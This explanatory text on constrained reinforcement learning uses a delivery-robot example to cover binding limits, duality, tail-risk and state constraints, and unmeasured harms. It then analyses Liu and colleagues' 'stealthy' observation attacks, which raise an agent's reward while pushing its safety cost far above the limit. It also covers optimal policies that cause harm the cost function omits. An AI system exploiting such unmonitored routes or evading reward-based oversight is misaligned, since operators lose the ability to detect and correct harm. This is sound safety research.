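With several costs, at least one limit must bind, meaning that the optimal policy's cost return equals it. Suppose the costs c₁, …, c_m have limits κ₁, …, κ_m, and an optimal policy π* stays strictly below all of them. A tempting policy π′ must break at least one limit. For each limit i that it breaks, we can calculate the largest safe mixing weight:

α_i = (κ_i − V_{c_i}(π*)) / (V_{c_i}(π′) − V_{c_i}(π*))

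Every α_i is positive, so we can mix π′ into π* using the smallest α_i as the weight on π′. The mixture stays within the limits that π′ exceeds because this weight is small enough, and it stays within the others because both policies do. It also earns more than π*, which is again a contradiction.

The argument uses spare room only in the limits that π′ breaks, so it also proves that, for every tempting policy, at least one of the limits that policy breaks must bind.

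Which limit binds depends on the numbers. Suppose the slow road, the main road and the short cut also use 1, 2 and 6 units of battery, with a limit of 2.5 on the average. Starting from the main road, the limit on close passes allows α up to 2/8 = 0.25, but the battery limit allows only 0.5/4 = 0.125. The optimal policy therefore takes the short cut one time in eight and the main road otherwise. It earns 6.5, uses exactly 2.5 units of battery and has a cost return of 3 close passes. The limit of 4 on close passes doesn't bind, even though the short cut by itself far exceeds it.

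### The best reward at each limit

Let P(κ) be the highest reward return of any feasible policy when the limit is κ. For the three roads, P rises with a slope of 2 up to κ = 2, because a higher limit lets the robot replace trips on the slow road with trips on the main road, and each replacement adds 4 in reward and 2 in cost. P then rises with a slope of 0.5 up to κ = 10, as the robot replaces trips on the main road with trips on the short cut, each adding 4 in reward and 8 in cost. Above κ = 10, P is constant.

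The curve is concave, so it never gets steeper as κ increases. If we take an optimal policy for each of two limits and mix them half and half, the mixture's cost return is at most the average of the two limits, and its reward return is the average of the two best rewards. The best reward at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards.

The boundary result also follows from concavity. The best reward, plotted against the cost limit, is a concave curve that never falls, so it can only become flat once it reaches its highest point. In a tempting problem, the curve hasn't reached that point at κ, so any lower limit would reduce the best reward. An optimal policy must therefore use its whole limit, because a policy with some left over would still be feasible under a slightly lower limit and would earn the same reward there.

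In the counterexamples, the best reward stays flat over a range of cost limits κ before it reaches its maximum. With deterministic policies, it jumps from 2 to 6 at κ = 2 and stays at 6 until it jumps to 10 at κ = 10. For the robot with two identical forks, it stays at 6 from κ = 2 until κ = 8 and then rises to 10. At any limit strictly inside these ranges, the best policy leaves part of the limit unused.

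### The multiplier as a price

The slope of the curve is also the price that makes the agent respect the limit of its own accord. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian of a policy is its reward return minus λ for each unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ)

If a policy stays below the cost limit, the Lagrangian adds λ times the unused part to its reward return. The dual function d(λ) is the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach for a given λ. A feasible policy's Lagrangian is never below its reward return, so d(λ) is at least P(κ) for every λ ≥ 0. The dual problem is to find an optimal multiplier, which is one that minimizes d(λ). The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and P(κ).

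For the three roads and a limit of 4, the dual function is the largest of three numbers:

d(λ) = max(2 + 4λ, 6 + 2λ, 10 − 6λ)

They belong to the slow road, the main road and the short cut. The function falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7 at λ = 0.5, then rises. Its lowest value equals the optimal reward return, so the gap is zero and the optimal multiplier is 0.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for a broad class of problems with continuous states and actions. They require bounded rewards and costs and the Slater condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below every limit:

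V_c(π) ≤ κ − ζ for some policy π and some ζ > 0

The largest such ζ is the Slater margin, which is 4 for the robot because the slow road has no cost. The main step of their proof uses the convexity of occupancy measures to show that the curve of best reward is concave. This result was useful because both returns are non-concave functions of the action probabilities, and for such functions the gap can be positive. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes the Slater condition as mild in practice because designers usually know a strictly feasible policy.

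Finite problems don't need the Slater condition for this purpose, because they are linear programmes, and these have no duality gap when they have an optimal solution. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses this fact to study how the best long-run average reward changes with the limit. The Slater condition is still useful because it keeps the multiplier from being arbitrarily large. If λ is optimal and the gap is zero, then the Lagrangian of the safest policy π_s, whose margin is ζ, is at most P(κ), so

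λ ≤ (P(κ) − V_r(π_s)) / ζ

For the robot, this gives a bound of (7 − 2)/4 = 1.25, above the multiplier's true value of 0.5. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows that with several limits, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers.

At λ = 0 the Lagrangian is the reward return, so d(0) is the highest reward return when the limit is ignored. If the duality gap is zero, the minimum of the dual function is P(κ), so λ = 0 is an optimal multiplier exactly when no policy has a reward return above P(κ). A problem with zero gap is therefore tempting exactly when λ = 0 is not an optimal multiplier. The table shows this for the three roads.

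| Cost limit κ | Best reward P(κ) | Optimal multipliers | Tempting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 or more | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | No |

At κ = 0 the Slater condition fails, because no policy has a cost below zero, and the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. At κ = 10 the short cut uses up the whole limit but the problem isn't tempting, so a binding limit doesn't prove that a problem is tempting.

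The equivalence can fail if there is a duality gap. Suppose a robot must always take the same road, and its limits are 4 for close passes and 4 for noise. A quiet road has a reward of 2 and no costs. Two fast roads each have a reward of 10, but one has 6 close passes and no noise, and the other has no close passes and a noise cost of 6. Each fast road breaks one limit, so the quiet road is optimal and both fast roads are tempting. Alternating equally between the fast roads would earn 10 and average 3 for each cost, which is within both limits, so the dual function cannot fall below 10. It equals 10 when both multipliers are zero, so zero multipliers are optimal despite the temptation.

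### What the price does and doesn't determine

Economists call the optimal multiplier a shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the optimal value would improve if we relaxed the constraint. We can derive this from the zero gap. When λ is optimal, no policy has a Lagrangian above P(κ), so every policy satisfies

V_r(π) ≤ P(κ) + λ(V_c(π) − κ)

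In the plot of best reward, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that touches the curve at κ and never passes below it. For the robot with a limit of 4, the line is 5 + V_c/2, the bound we used earlier to show that no feasible policy earns more than 7. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves the corresponding relation for a class of constrained learning problems outside reinforcement learning. At a corner of the curve, several lines touch it without passing below, so the table gives a range of multipliers at κ = 2 and κ = 10.

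If the town raises the limit from 4 to 5, the robot gains 0.5 in reward. Such predictions are reliable only for small changes, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes for shadow prices in general. If the town instead lowered the limit to 1, using the shadow price of 0.5 would give a prediction of 5.5 for the best reward, but the true value is 4. Because the curve is concave, the prediction can be too high but never too low.

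By the same inequality, a feasible policy that leaves s of the limit unused has a reward return of at most P(κ) − λs. If λ = 0.5, a robot whose reward return is within 0.1 of the optimum can leave at most 0.2 of its limit unused. This bound is useful when a neural network gives every action some probability and no exactly optimal policy exists, because policies with nearly optimal reward must still use nearly all of the limit.

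Knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the optimal policy. At 0.5 per close pass, the main road scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the short cut scores 10 − 5 = 5, so every mixture of the two also scores 5. Only the mixture with a quarter of trips on the short cut is optimal under the limit. With a slightly higher multiplier the robot would always take the main road, and with a slightly lower one, always the short cut. Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained problem and its dual as equivalent, which is right for the best reward but too strong for the policies. Because the multiplier does not determine the policy, algorithms that adjust it during training also run into difficulties.

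Their theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy. For a network that can match every policy to within ε in each state, they show that the lowest value of the dual function falls short of P(κ) by at most a constant times ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1−γ multiplies the error by 100. They tested this in a simulated grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they maximised the Lagrangian exactly, but it grew when they grouped neighbouring cells and made the agent treat each group as one state.

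Paternain and colleagues concede that many networks used in practice cannot match every policy, because they output only a distribution's mean and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve cannot divide its trips between two widely separated roads without sometimes steering between them. Its achievable returns may not include the straight line that the boundary proof relies on, as was the case for the robot at the two forks.

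## How can an optimal policy still be unsafe?

An optimal policy is only guaranteed to keep its expected discounted cost from the starting distribution within a limit. It can still have some episodes with very high costs, exceed the limit when started from particular states, or enter a state from which it can no longer avoid harm. It can also cause harm that the cost function doesn't measure.

### Costly episodes

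With a limit of 4, the robot in the second town takes the main road for three quarters of its deliveries and the short cut for the rest. If every trip on the main road has exactly 2 close passes and every trip on the short cut has exactly 10, the average is 4, but a quarter of the deliveries have 10 close passes, two and a half times the limit.

The limit on average cost restricts how often very bad episodes happen, but the guarantee is weak when the harm is serious. Because costs are never negative, a policy with an average cost of 4 can reach a cost of 10 in at most 40% of episodes, and a cost of 100 in at most 4%.

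A designer who cares about individual episodes can constrain something other than the average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common forms of constraint. If C is the total cost of one episode, the strictest limit on episodes is

Pr(C ≤ κ) = 1

The shortcut breaks this limit on every trip, so the robot must always take the main road, which lowers its reward return from 7 to 6.

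A chance constraint instead bounds the probability of exceeding the limit:

Pr(C > κ) ≤ δ

If at most one episode in ten may exceed 4, the robot can take the short cut on 10% of its trips. It then earns an average of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 per trip.

A third option is to limit the mean cost of the worst episodes, which is the conditional value at risk. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the name average value at risk and define it through quantiles. Let VaR_τ(C) be the smallest number that C stays at or below with probability at least τ. Then

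CVaR_α(C) = 1/(1−α) × the integral of VaR_τ(C) over τ from α to 1

For the worst quarter of episodes, α is 0.75. If the robot takes the short cut with probability q, where q is at most 0.25, its worst quarter consists of all its trips on the short cut plus enough trips on the main road to make up the quarter. Their mean cost is

(10q + 2(0.25 − q)) / 0.25 = 2 + 32q

A limit of 4 on this mean allows q = 1/16, and the reward return is 6 + 4/16 = 6.25.

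| Limit | Trips by the short cut | Reward return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 4 | 25% | 7 | 4 |
| At most one episode in ten above 4 | 10% | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Worst quarter averages at most 4 | 6.25% | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Every episode at most 4 | 0% | 6 | 2 |

The chance constraint does not account for how far an episode exceeds the limit. If the short cut had 100 close passes instead of 10, the robot could still take it on 10% of trips, and its average cost would be 11.8. A chance constraint is therefore not always stricter than a limit on the average. The limit on the worst quarter is always stricter, because the average over the worst episodes is at least as high as the average over all of them. With 100 close passes on the short cut, this limit would allow the robot to take it on only about one trip in 200.

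The definitions of optimal and tempting stay the same under each of these limits, except that a feasible policy is now one that satisfies the new limit. The policy that takes the short cut a quarter of the time is optimal when the limit applies to the average. Under each of the other three limits it is tempting, because it earns 7 and no feasible policy earns that much. Tempting policies are still infeasible in every case, because the proof doesn't depend on which limit defines feasibility.

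The result that an optimal policy uses its whole limit is less robust. It still holds for the chance constraint and the limit on the worst quarter if the agent can mix policies. Adding a small share of a tempting policy changes the probability of a violation, or the mean of the worst quarter, only slightly, so an agent below its limit could earn more. But if every episode must stay within the limit, even a tiny share of trips on the short cut violates the constraint. The optimal policy then always takes the main road and leaves half of the limit unused.

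Limits on the average remain popular mainly because they are easier to work with. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the cost return has the same mathematical structure as the reward return, so Lagrangian methods can combine the two into a single reward if both use the same discount factor. Problems with chance constraints are much harder to solve directly, so most researchers use approximations or make strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics.

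One of these approximations uses a limit on expected cost. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps in unsafe states, so limiting that number to 0.1 keeps the probability at or below 10%. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. If a robot always spends ten steps in an unsafe area once it enters, the limit allows it to enter in only 1% of episodes.

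For harms that accumulate, the average is the right quantity to limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a rover's energy budget and wheel damage. If the delivery robot's cost measured tyre wear, one trip with 10 units of wear and three with 2 units each would be no worse than four trips with 4 units each. Over 1,000 deliveries, the robot's average wear per trip would almost always lie between 3.6 and 4.4 units, so its owner could plan the maintenance. A collision with a pedestrian is different because careful trips afterwards don't undo it.

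### Exceeding the limit from particular states

Because the cost return is an average over starting states, a policy can satisfy the limit on average but exceed it from some starting states. Suppose the robot starts 90% of its deliveries at a depot where its policy has an expected cost of 2, and the other 10% at a depot beside a school, where the expected cost is 22. The cost return is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4, so the policy is feasible, even though its expected cost from the depot by the school is more than five times the limit. Averaging harm over a language model's prompts can hide a dangerous group of prompts in the same way.

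An optimal policy may even exceed the cost limit after a warning. Ho and colleagues describe a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A has a higher reward but a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover has a sensor that identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of driving through it is 0.8 × 10 = 8, but the optimal policy still goes in. If the sensor reports no rocks, the expected cost is only 2. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is exactly 5. Half of the time, then, the rover enters tunnel A after a report of rocks, even though a tunnel without rocks is available.

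Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. Forbidding randomised policies doesn't prevent it, because the rover's policy is already deterministic. The planning algorithm has correctly solved the problem as the designer stated it.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. If the agent could do better from some state, it could switch to the better behaviour there, which would also improve its return from the start. A cost limit may rule out this switch, because the cost of the new behaviour counts toward the same limit as the costs the agent incurs in other possible futures.

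Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse it in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The expected share of time in bad states may be at most 12.5%. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a earns 10 per step, and action b earns 20 per step but leads to 10% of the time in bad states.

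If the agent chooses b, the overall share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is above the limit, so the optimal policy chooses a. An agent that started in y would choose b, because 10% is within the limit. The optimal policy from the original starting state is therefore no longer optimal once the agent reaches y.

Chong and colleagues show that a form of the principle still holds if the limit changes from state to state. The unrewarding region uses up 0.5 × 20% = 10 percentage points of the limit. This leaves 2.5 points for a branch that occurs half the time, so the limit at y is 5%, and action a is optimal under that limit. The multiplier, unlike the limit, is the same in every state the policy can reach, so an agent that maximises reward minus the multiplier times cost has no reason to change its plans.

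The adjusted limit can become extremely loose in unlikely states. In another example by Chong and colleagues, a person may be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If they don't win the lottery and don't buy a yacht, they are broke 20% of the time, which is 10 points below the limit. With a 1% chance of winning, the losing branch leaves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 percentage points unused. The winning branch can use all of these, so its limit is 30% + 9.9%/0.01 = 1,020% of the time. A limit above 100% has no effect, and the optimal policy for a lottery winner is to squander the money.

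Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which requires each run's long-run share of time in bad states to stay within the limit with probability 1. A policy that satisfies this from the start also satisfies it from every state it can reach, so the lottery winner may no longer squander the money. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989), this constraint is equivalent to a limit on the expected average in some classes of processes, but in many others the two constraints lead to different feasible and optimal policies.

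In Haviv's own example, however, a sample-path constraint leaves no feasible policy, because half of all runs enter the region where the share is 20%. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only the consequences of decisions. The agent in y can't affect whether the process enters the unrewarding region, so they would apply the limit only to the regions the agent can choose between, and the agent would then choose b. This is sensible if the limit is used to judge the agent's choices, but it fails if the limit is meant to bound total harm, because the overall share rises to 15%.

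Under the recursive constraint that Ho and colleagues propose, the expected cost so far plus the expected discounted future cost must not exceed the limit after any possible history. When the sensor reports rocks, the rover must now take tunnel B. It may still enter tunnel A after a report of no rocks, even though this report is wrong one time in five. The actual cost can therefore exceed the limit by chance, but the rover can't choose an action that raises the expected cost above it. The constraint resembles that of Gan and Mandal, which also applies after every history but covers only future costs.

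Bellman's principle holds again under the recursive constraint, and if any policy satisfies the constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal. On benchmark problems, Ho and colleagues found that self-destructive behaviour was common under the ordinary limit, and that their method avoided it while earning comparable rewards. For the delivery robot, the recursive constraint has the same effect as a limit on every episode.

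Requiring safety in every state can also make learning unstable. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) study agents that must keep the probability of failure below a threshold in every state. In their example, an agent stands between a failure state on the left and a second square on the right. It moves in its chosen direction with probability p and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second square, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise moves back. The agent loses a point for every step, so it prefers short episodes, and going left usually ends the episode at once.

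Suppose p = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9. Always going left fails with probability 0.95, so a simple learning algorithm switches to going right. It then evaluates a single move to the left, assuming the agent will go right from then on. This fails with probability 0.89, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm switches back to going left. But going left every time is unsafe, so the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues prevent this oscillation with their own recursive constraints.

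Tail-risk limits can also be inconsistent over time, as Chow and Pavone point out. Suppose a robot's policy has exactly 4 close passes on every trip in wet weather. In dry weather, it has 8 on one trip in eight and none on the others. In either kind of weather, the worst quarter of trips averages 4. If wet and dry weather are equally likely, the worst quarter of all trips is made up of the one sixteenth with 8 close passes and another three sixteenths with 4, which average 5. The policy therefore breaks a limit of 4 when assessed before the weather is known, but would satisfy it when assessed afterward in either kind of weather.

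Limits on variance, which are useful in finance, can have stranger effects. Chow and Pavone describe a process whose first stage costs either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One policy adds 10 afterwards, so the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. If the variance limit is below 25, the optimal policy adds 20 when the first stage cost 0 and 10 when it cost 10. The total is then always 20, so the agent meets the limit by deliberately giving up what it saved in the first stage.

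Chow and Pavone restore recursive planning by including the remaining limit in the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and divides the remaining limit among the possible next states. When the limit applies to an average, this makes the plan consistent but no safer, because the agent can still assign a very large limit to an unlikely state, such as having won the lottery.

### States from which harm is unavoidable

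Some constraints apply to states and must hold at every step. Suppose the delivery robot must never cross a stop line. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step, and it then moves at the new speed. If it is 5 metres from the line and its speed is 4, the hardest braking takes it forward 3 metres, then 2, then 1, which adds up to 6 metres. With this braking it doesn't cross the line until the third step, but no policy can prevent it from crossing. The robot needs at least v(v−1)/2 metres to stop from a speed of v.

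*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the real constraint, which must hold forever, from the planning constraint, which an algorithm checks over a limited number of steps. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the planning constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if it and every state the agent later reaches are initially feasible, no matter which policy the agent chooses at each step from those that satisfy the planning constraint.

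Suppose the robot plans only one step ahead and checks that its next move won't cross the line. At 5 metres and a speed of 4, its state is initially feasible, because it can brake and stay behind the line for now, but not endlessly feasible, because it will soon have no permitted move.

A robot standing still 3 metres from the line isn't endlessly feasible either. It can accelerate to a speed of 1 and then to 2, and each move passes the one-step check, but it is then at the line and can't stop. It could also have stayed where it was, but endless feasibility has to hold for every permitted choice because the reward determines which one the agent makes. A robot that earns reward for speed would accelerate.

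The term "persistent feasibility" comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. There, persistent feasibility usually requires only that some control keeps the following states feasible. The standing robot meets this weaker requirement because it can remain still.

Yang and colleagues define the maximum endlessly feasible region as the union of the endlessly feasible regions under all planning constraints. They prove that it contains exactly the states from which some policy can satisfy the real constraint forever. For the robot, these are the states at least v(v−1)/2 metres from the line. If the planning constraint requires the next state to be in this region, every permitted move keeps the robot safe, and the initially and endlessly feasible regions are the same.

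A planning constraint weaker than this makes more states initially feasible but fewer endlessly feasible. The robot has more freedom at first, but it is more likely to reach a state where it can no longer avoid violating the safety constraint. In Yang and colleagues' simulated braking task, a controller that planned five steps ahead still braked too late.

Whether a state is safe also depends on the policy. At 3 metres from the line and a speed of 3, a robot that brakes immediately moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops just in time. A policy that waits one step before braking reaches the line at a speed of 3 and crosses it. The state is therefore in the maximum region but not in this policy's feasible region. A policy's feasible region usually grows during training. In the braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps violated the constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps satisfied it.

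*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* also uses policy-dependent feasible sets, and trains a neural network to estimate a measure of future risk. If the policy and dynamics are deterministic, the exact value of this measure is zero inside the feasible set and nonzero outside it. In a braking task, the resulting policy was feasible in every state tested and performed on average 1.05% worse than the best possible.

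A constrained Markov decision process can express a constraint on states if the cost is 1 in every state that violates it and the limit is 0. In a deterministic process, the cost return from a state is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint. A positive limit can permit violations far in the future, because discounting shrinks their contribution to the cost return. With γ = 0.9, a single violation 50 steps ahead adds only about 0.005.

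Costs of this kind also give a learning algorithm little information. A robot that stops a centimetre from the line has the same cost as one that stops 10 metres away. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, records the worst value of the constraint function along the whole path, which shows how close the robot came to crossing. Computing this exactly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Neural networks can approximate it, but Yang and colleagues note that these approximations often lack formal guarantees. Other methods guarantee safety in a region that may be much smaller than the largest one possible.

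When constraints apply to states, feasibility depends on both the policy and the state. A policy is tempting from a given state if it earns more than the best policy that satisfies the constraint from there. From a state outside the maximum region, no policy is feasible, so none is optimal or tempting. In such a state, Lee and colleagues would have the agent choose the action least likely to lead to failure. This rule doesn't help the robot 5 metres from the line at a speed of 4, because every action is certain to lead to failure. The designer would also have to measure how serious each violation is, because braking hard at least reduces the robot's speed to 1 when it crosses the line.

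### Harm that the cost function omits

All these constraints take the cost function, or the set of safe states, as given. Suppose the second town opens a cycle lane to delivery robots. A trip along it earns 9 and has 1 close pass with a pedestrian. The trip also forces five cyclists into traffic, but the robot's cost function counts only close passes with pedestrians.

With a limit of 4 on the average cost, the optimal policy now takes the cycle lane two thirds of the time and the short cut otherwise. It earns 9.33 and forces 3.3 cyclists into traffic per delivery. A stricter limit, which caps the cost of every episode at 4, makes this worse. It rules out the short cut, so the robot always takes the cycle lane and forces five cyclists into traffic per delivery.

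If each of these cyclists counted as a cost of 1, a trip along the cycle lane would cost 6. The optimal policy under the same limit would then split its trips equally between the main road and the cycle lane and earn 7.5. Under the complete cost function, the policy that was optimal under the incomplete one has a cost of 7.33 and earns more than 7.5, so it is tempting.

An optimal policy can be unsafe when the recorded cost omits some harm. Suppose the complete cost is the recorded cost plus the omitted harm, which is never negative, and the limit stays the same. Every policy that is feasible under the complete cost is then also feasible under the recorded cost, so the omission can never lower the best reward that a feasible policy can earn. If the omission raises that reward, every policy that is optimal under the recorded cost earns more than any policy that is feasible under the complete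 cost. These optimal policies are then, by definition, tempting in the complete problem.

An operator can't detect the omission by checking the recorded cost, which is still 4, as it was before the cycle lane opened. The reward return has risen from 7 to 9.33, which could mean that the robot has found a better route or that it is doing harm that the recorded cost leaves out. Someone has to watch the cycle lane to find out which.

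## What happens when the policy's observations are slightly wrong?

The policies so far act on the true state, but a real robot acts on sensor readings, and a small error in those readings can push a feasible policy over its cost limit. Liu and colleagues introduced the three definitions in a paper about this problem, and their main experiment measures how much damage such errors do.

The delivery robot in the second town has a cost limit of 4, and it reaches the optimal returns of 7 and 4 if it takes the short cut with the lightest quarter of its parcels. Suppose parcel weights are spread evenly between 0 and 4 kg. The robot then takes the short cut when its scale reads less than 1 kg and the main road otherwise.

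If the scale reads 0.2 kg too low, the robot takes the short cut with every parcel under 1.2 kg, which is 30% of them. Its reward return rises to 7.2 and its cost return to 4.4, which is above the limit. If the scale reads 0.2 kg too high, the robot takes the short cut on only 20% of trips, and its returns fall to 6.8 and 3.6. If the errors are random and as often high as low, the misjudged parcels on either side of 1 kg cancel out, and the returns stay at 7 and 4.

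### Errors that raise cost and errors that raise reward

An observation error is a function ν that replaces the true state s with a reported state ν(s). The agent chooses action a with probability π(a|ν(s)), but the action still takes effect in s. The error size ε is the largest distance allowed between s and ν(s). In the experiments, each number in the observation may be off by at most ε.

The combination of a policy and an error, written π∘ν, gives the probability of each action in each true state. It is therefore also a policy, with its own reward and cost returns.

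In ordinary robust reinforcement learning, as Xu and colleagues describe it in their survey, researchers usually look for the errors that lower the reward most, and train agents to do well in spite of them. Liu and colleagues study two other worst cases:

ν_MC = the allowed error with the highest V_c(π∘ν)

ν_MR = the allowed error with the highest V_r(π∘ν)

An error that raises cost is an obvious danger. An error that raises reward sounds harmless, because reward is what the designer wants. But suppose it pushes the reward return of an optimal policy above the optimum:

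V_r(π*∘ν) > V_r(π*)

Then π*∘ν is tempting by definition, so it breaks the limit, as every tempting policy does. The error has increased the robot's reward and made it unsafe, as the scale did when it read too low.

This guarantee holds only if the errors are large enough to raise the reward, an assumption Liu and colleagues state explicitly. If every parcel weighed either 0.5 kg or 3 kg, an error of 0.2 kg would never change the robot's choice of road. Its policy could be optimal, with a cost return exactly at the limit, and errors of that size still wouldn't push the cost over the limit.

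The policy also has to be optimal to begin with. A robot that always takes the main road has returns of 6 and 2, but it could earn up to 7 without breaking the limit, so an error might improve the policy's performance.

The proof also assumes that π*∘ν belongs to Π, the set of policies under consideration. This can fail when Π is restricted, for example to the policies that a given neural network can represent. Suppose the robot's software allows only 0, 2 or 4 kg as the weight below which it takes the short cut. Setting it to 2 kg gives a cost return of 6, which is over the limit, so 0 kg is optimal and the robot always takes the main road. If the scale reads 0.2 kg too low, the lightest 5% of parcels have readings below zero and go by the short cut. The reward return is then 6.2, which is above the optimum for Π, and the cost return is 2.4, so the policy is still feasible.

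Liu and colleagues call an error stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward return. They reason that operators can easily monitor progress on the task, while a constraint violation may not show until the robot hits something. They consider treating a higher return as suspicious too, but argue that designers usually set an alarm for poor performance because it is hard to say what return is too high. This seems right for a trained neural network, whose optimal reward return nobody knows.

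### The experiment

Liu and colleagues tested three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") on the two tasks described earlier, running fast between two boundaries (Run) and running in a circle (Circle). A robot incurs a cost at every step that breaks a safety rule, and the cost limit was 5. They trained the policies with PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a multiplier during training, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They then tested each policy for 50 episodes of 100 to 300 steps. The error size was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two.

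To find harmful errors, they trained networks to estimate future reward and future cost, then searched at each step for the allowed observation with the highest estimate. The table shows average totals per episode.

| Task | Reward, correct observations | Reward, reward-raising errors | Cost, correct observations | Cost, random errors | Cost, cost-raising errors | Cost, reward-raising errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
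| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 20.5 | 79 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 66 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 39 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67 | 81 |

Every policy stays below the cost limit of 5 when its observations are correct, but exceeds it under observation errors that raise reward. Under these errors, the car in the Run task reaches a cost of 184 in a 200-step episode while earning 11% more reward. The standard deviation of its cost between episodes is only about 0.5, which would fit a car that soon passes the speed limit and stays above it.

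Random observation errors alone push the average cost above the limit in four of the six tasks, so a designer has to worry about them even if nobody is trying to cause an accident.

Errors that lower the reward did much less harm. Liu and colleagues tested them on four tasks, and the average cost was never above 1.2. This makes sense on Run, where a robot that slows down earns less and keeps to the speed limit. But they give no such results for Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, and a related test suggests the pattern may not hold there. In that test, errors chosen to change the drone's actions as much as possible cut its reward on Circle from 707 to 265 and raised its cost to 42, more than in either of the two worst cases in the table.

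Three other constrained learning algorithms (FOCOPS, CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian) have the same problem as PPO-Lagrangian. With them, the car's average cost on Run was below 0.5 when observations were correct and between 14 and 159 under reward-raising errors, so the figure of 184 is at the high end.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) partially replicated this in *TCRL*, testing cost-raising errors with ten random seeds on tasks for a car and a rolling ball. The car's cost on Run rose from 0 to 282. Reward also rose, by 7% to 13% across their four tasks, although the errors were chosen only to raise cost. We would expect this if dangerous behaviour earns more reward in these tasks, but they didn't test reward-raising errors. Their numbers also need checking, because three of their average costs and the accompanying standard deviations match, to two decimal places, figures that Liu and colleagues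 report for different robots, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

### Does temptation explain the violations?

On two of the Circle tasks, errors meant to raise the reward lowered it, from 447 to 296 for the car and from 707 to 122 for the drone. Reporting the correct state is always allowed, so the highest reward over all allowed errors is at least the undisturbed reward, and the search must have missed the best errors by a wide margin. The argument from temptation applies only when the reward rises above the optimum, so it can't explain why the costs on these two tasks reached 89 and 20.

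The drone may have crashed. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disturbed a drone's observations on the same task. As the error size rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The cost per step nearly tripled, but the total cost fell because the episodes were so short. If the same thing happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the drone's low reward and fairly modest cost would both make sense.

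The search for cost-raising errors also failed to find the errors that produce the most cost on Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle. Reward-raising errors produced more cost on these tasks, which would have been impossible if the search had found the true maximum. Liu and colleagues instead present the result as a surprising strength of reward-raising errors.

One likely reason is the quality of the estimates. Liu and colleagues suggest that giving the reward estimate more weight should work better when it is more accurate than the cost estimate. Reward may be easier to estimate because robots earn it at nearly every step but incur costs only when they break a rule. The search also picks each observation as if all later ones would be correct, but the errors continue for the whole episode.

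On the remaining four tasks the reward rose, and the costs are consistent with temptation. However, the argument strictly applies only to optimal policies, and the trained policies are approximations. The disturbed car with a reward of 625 breaks the limit, but we can only presume that its reward exceeds the optimum, because nobody has computed the optimal reward return for these tasks.

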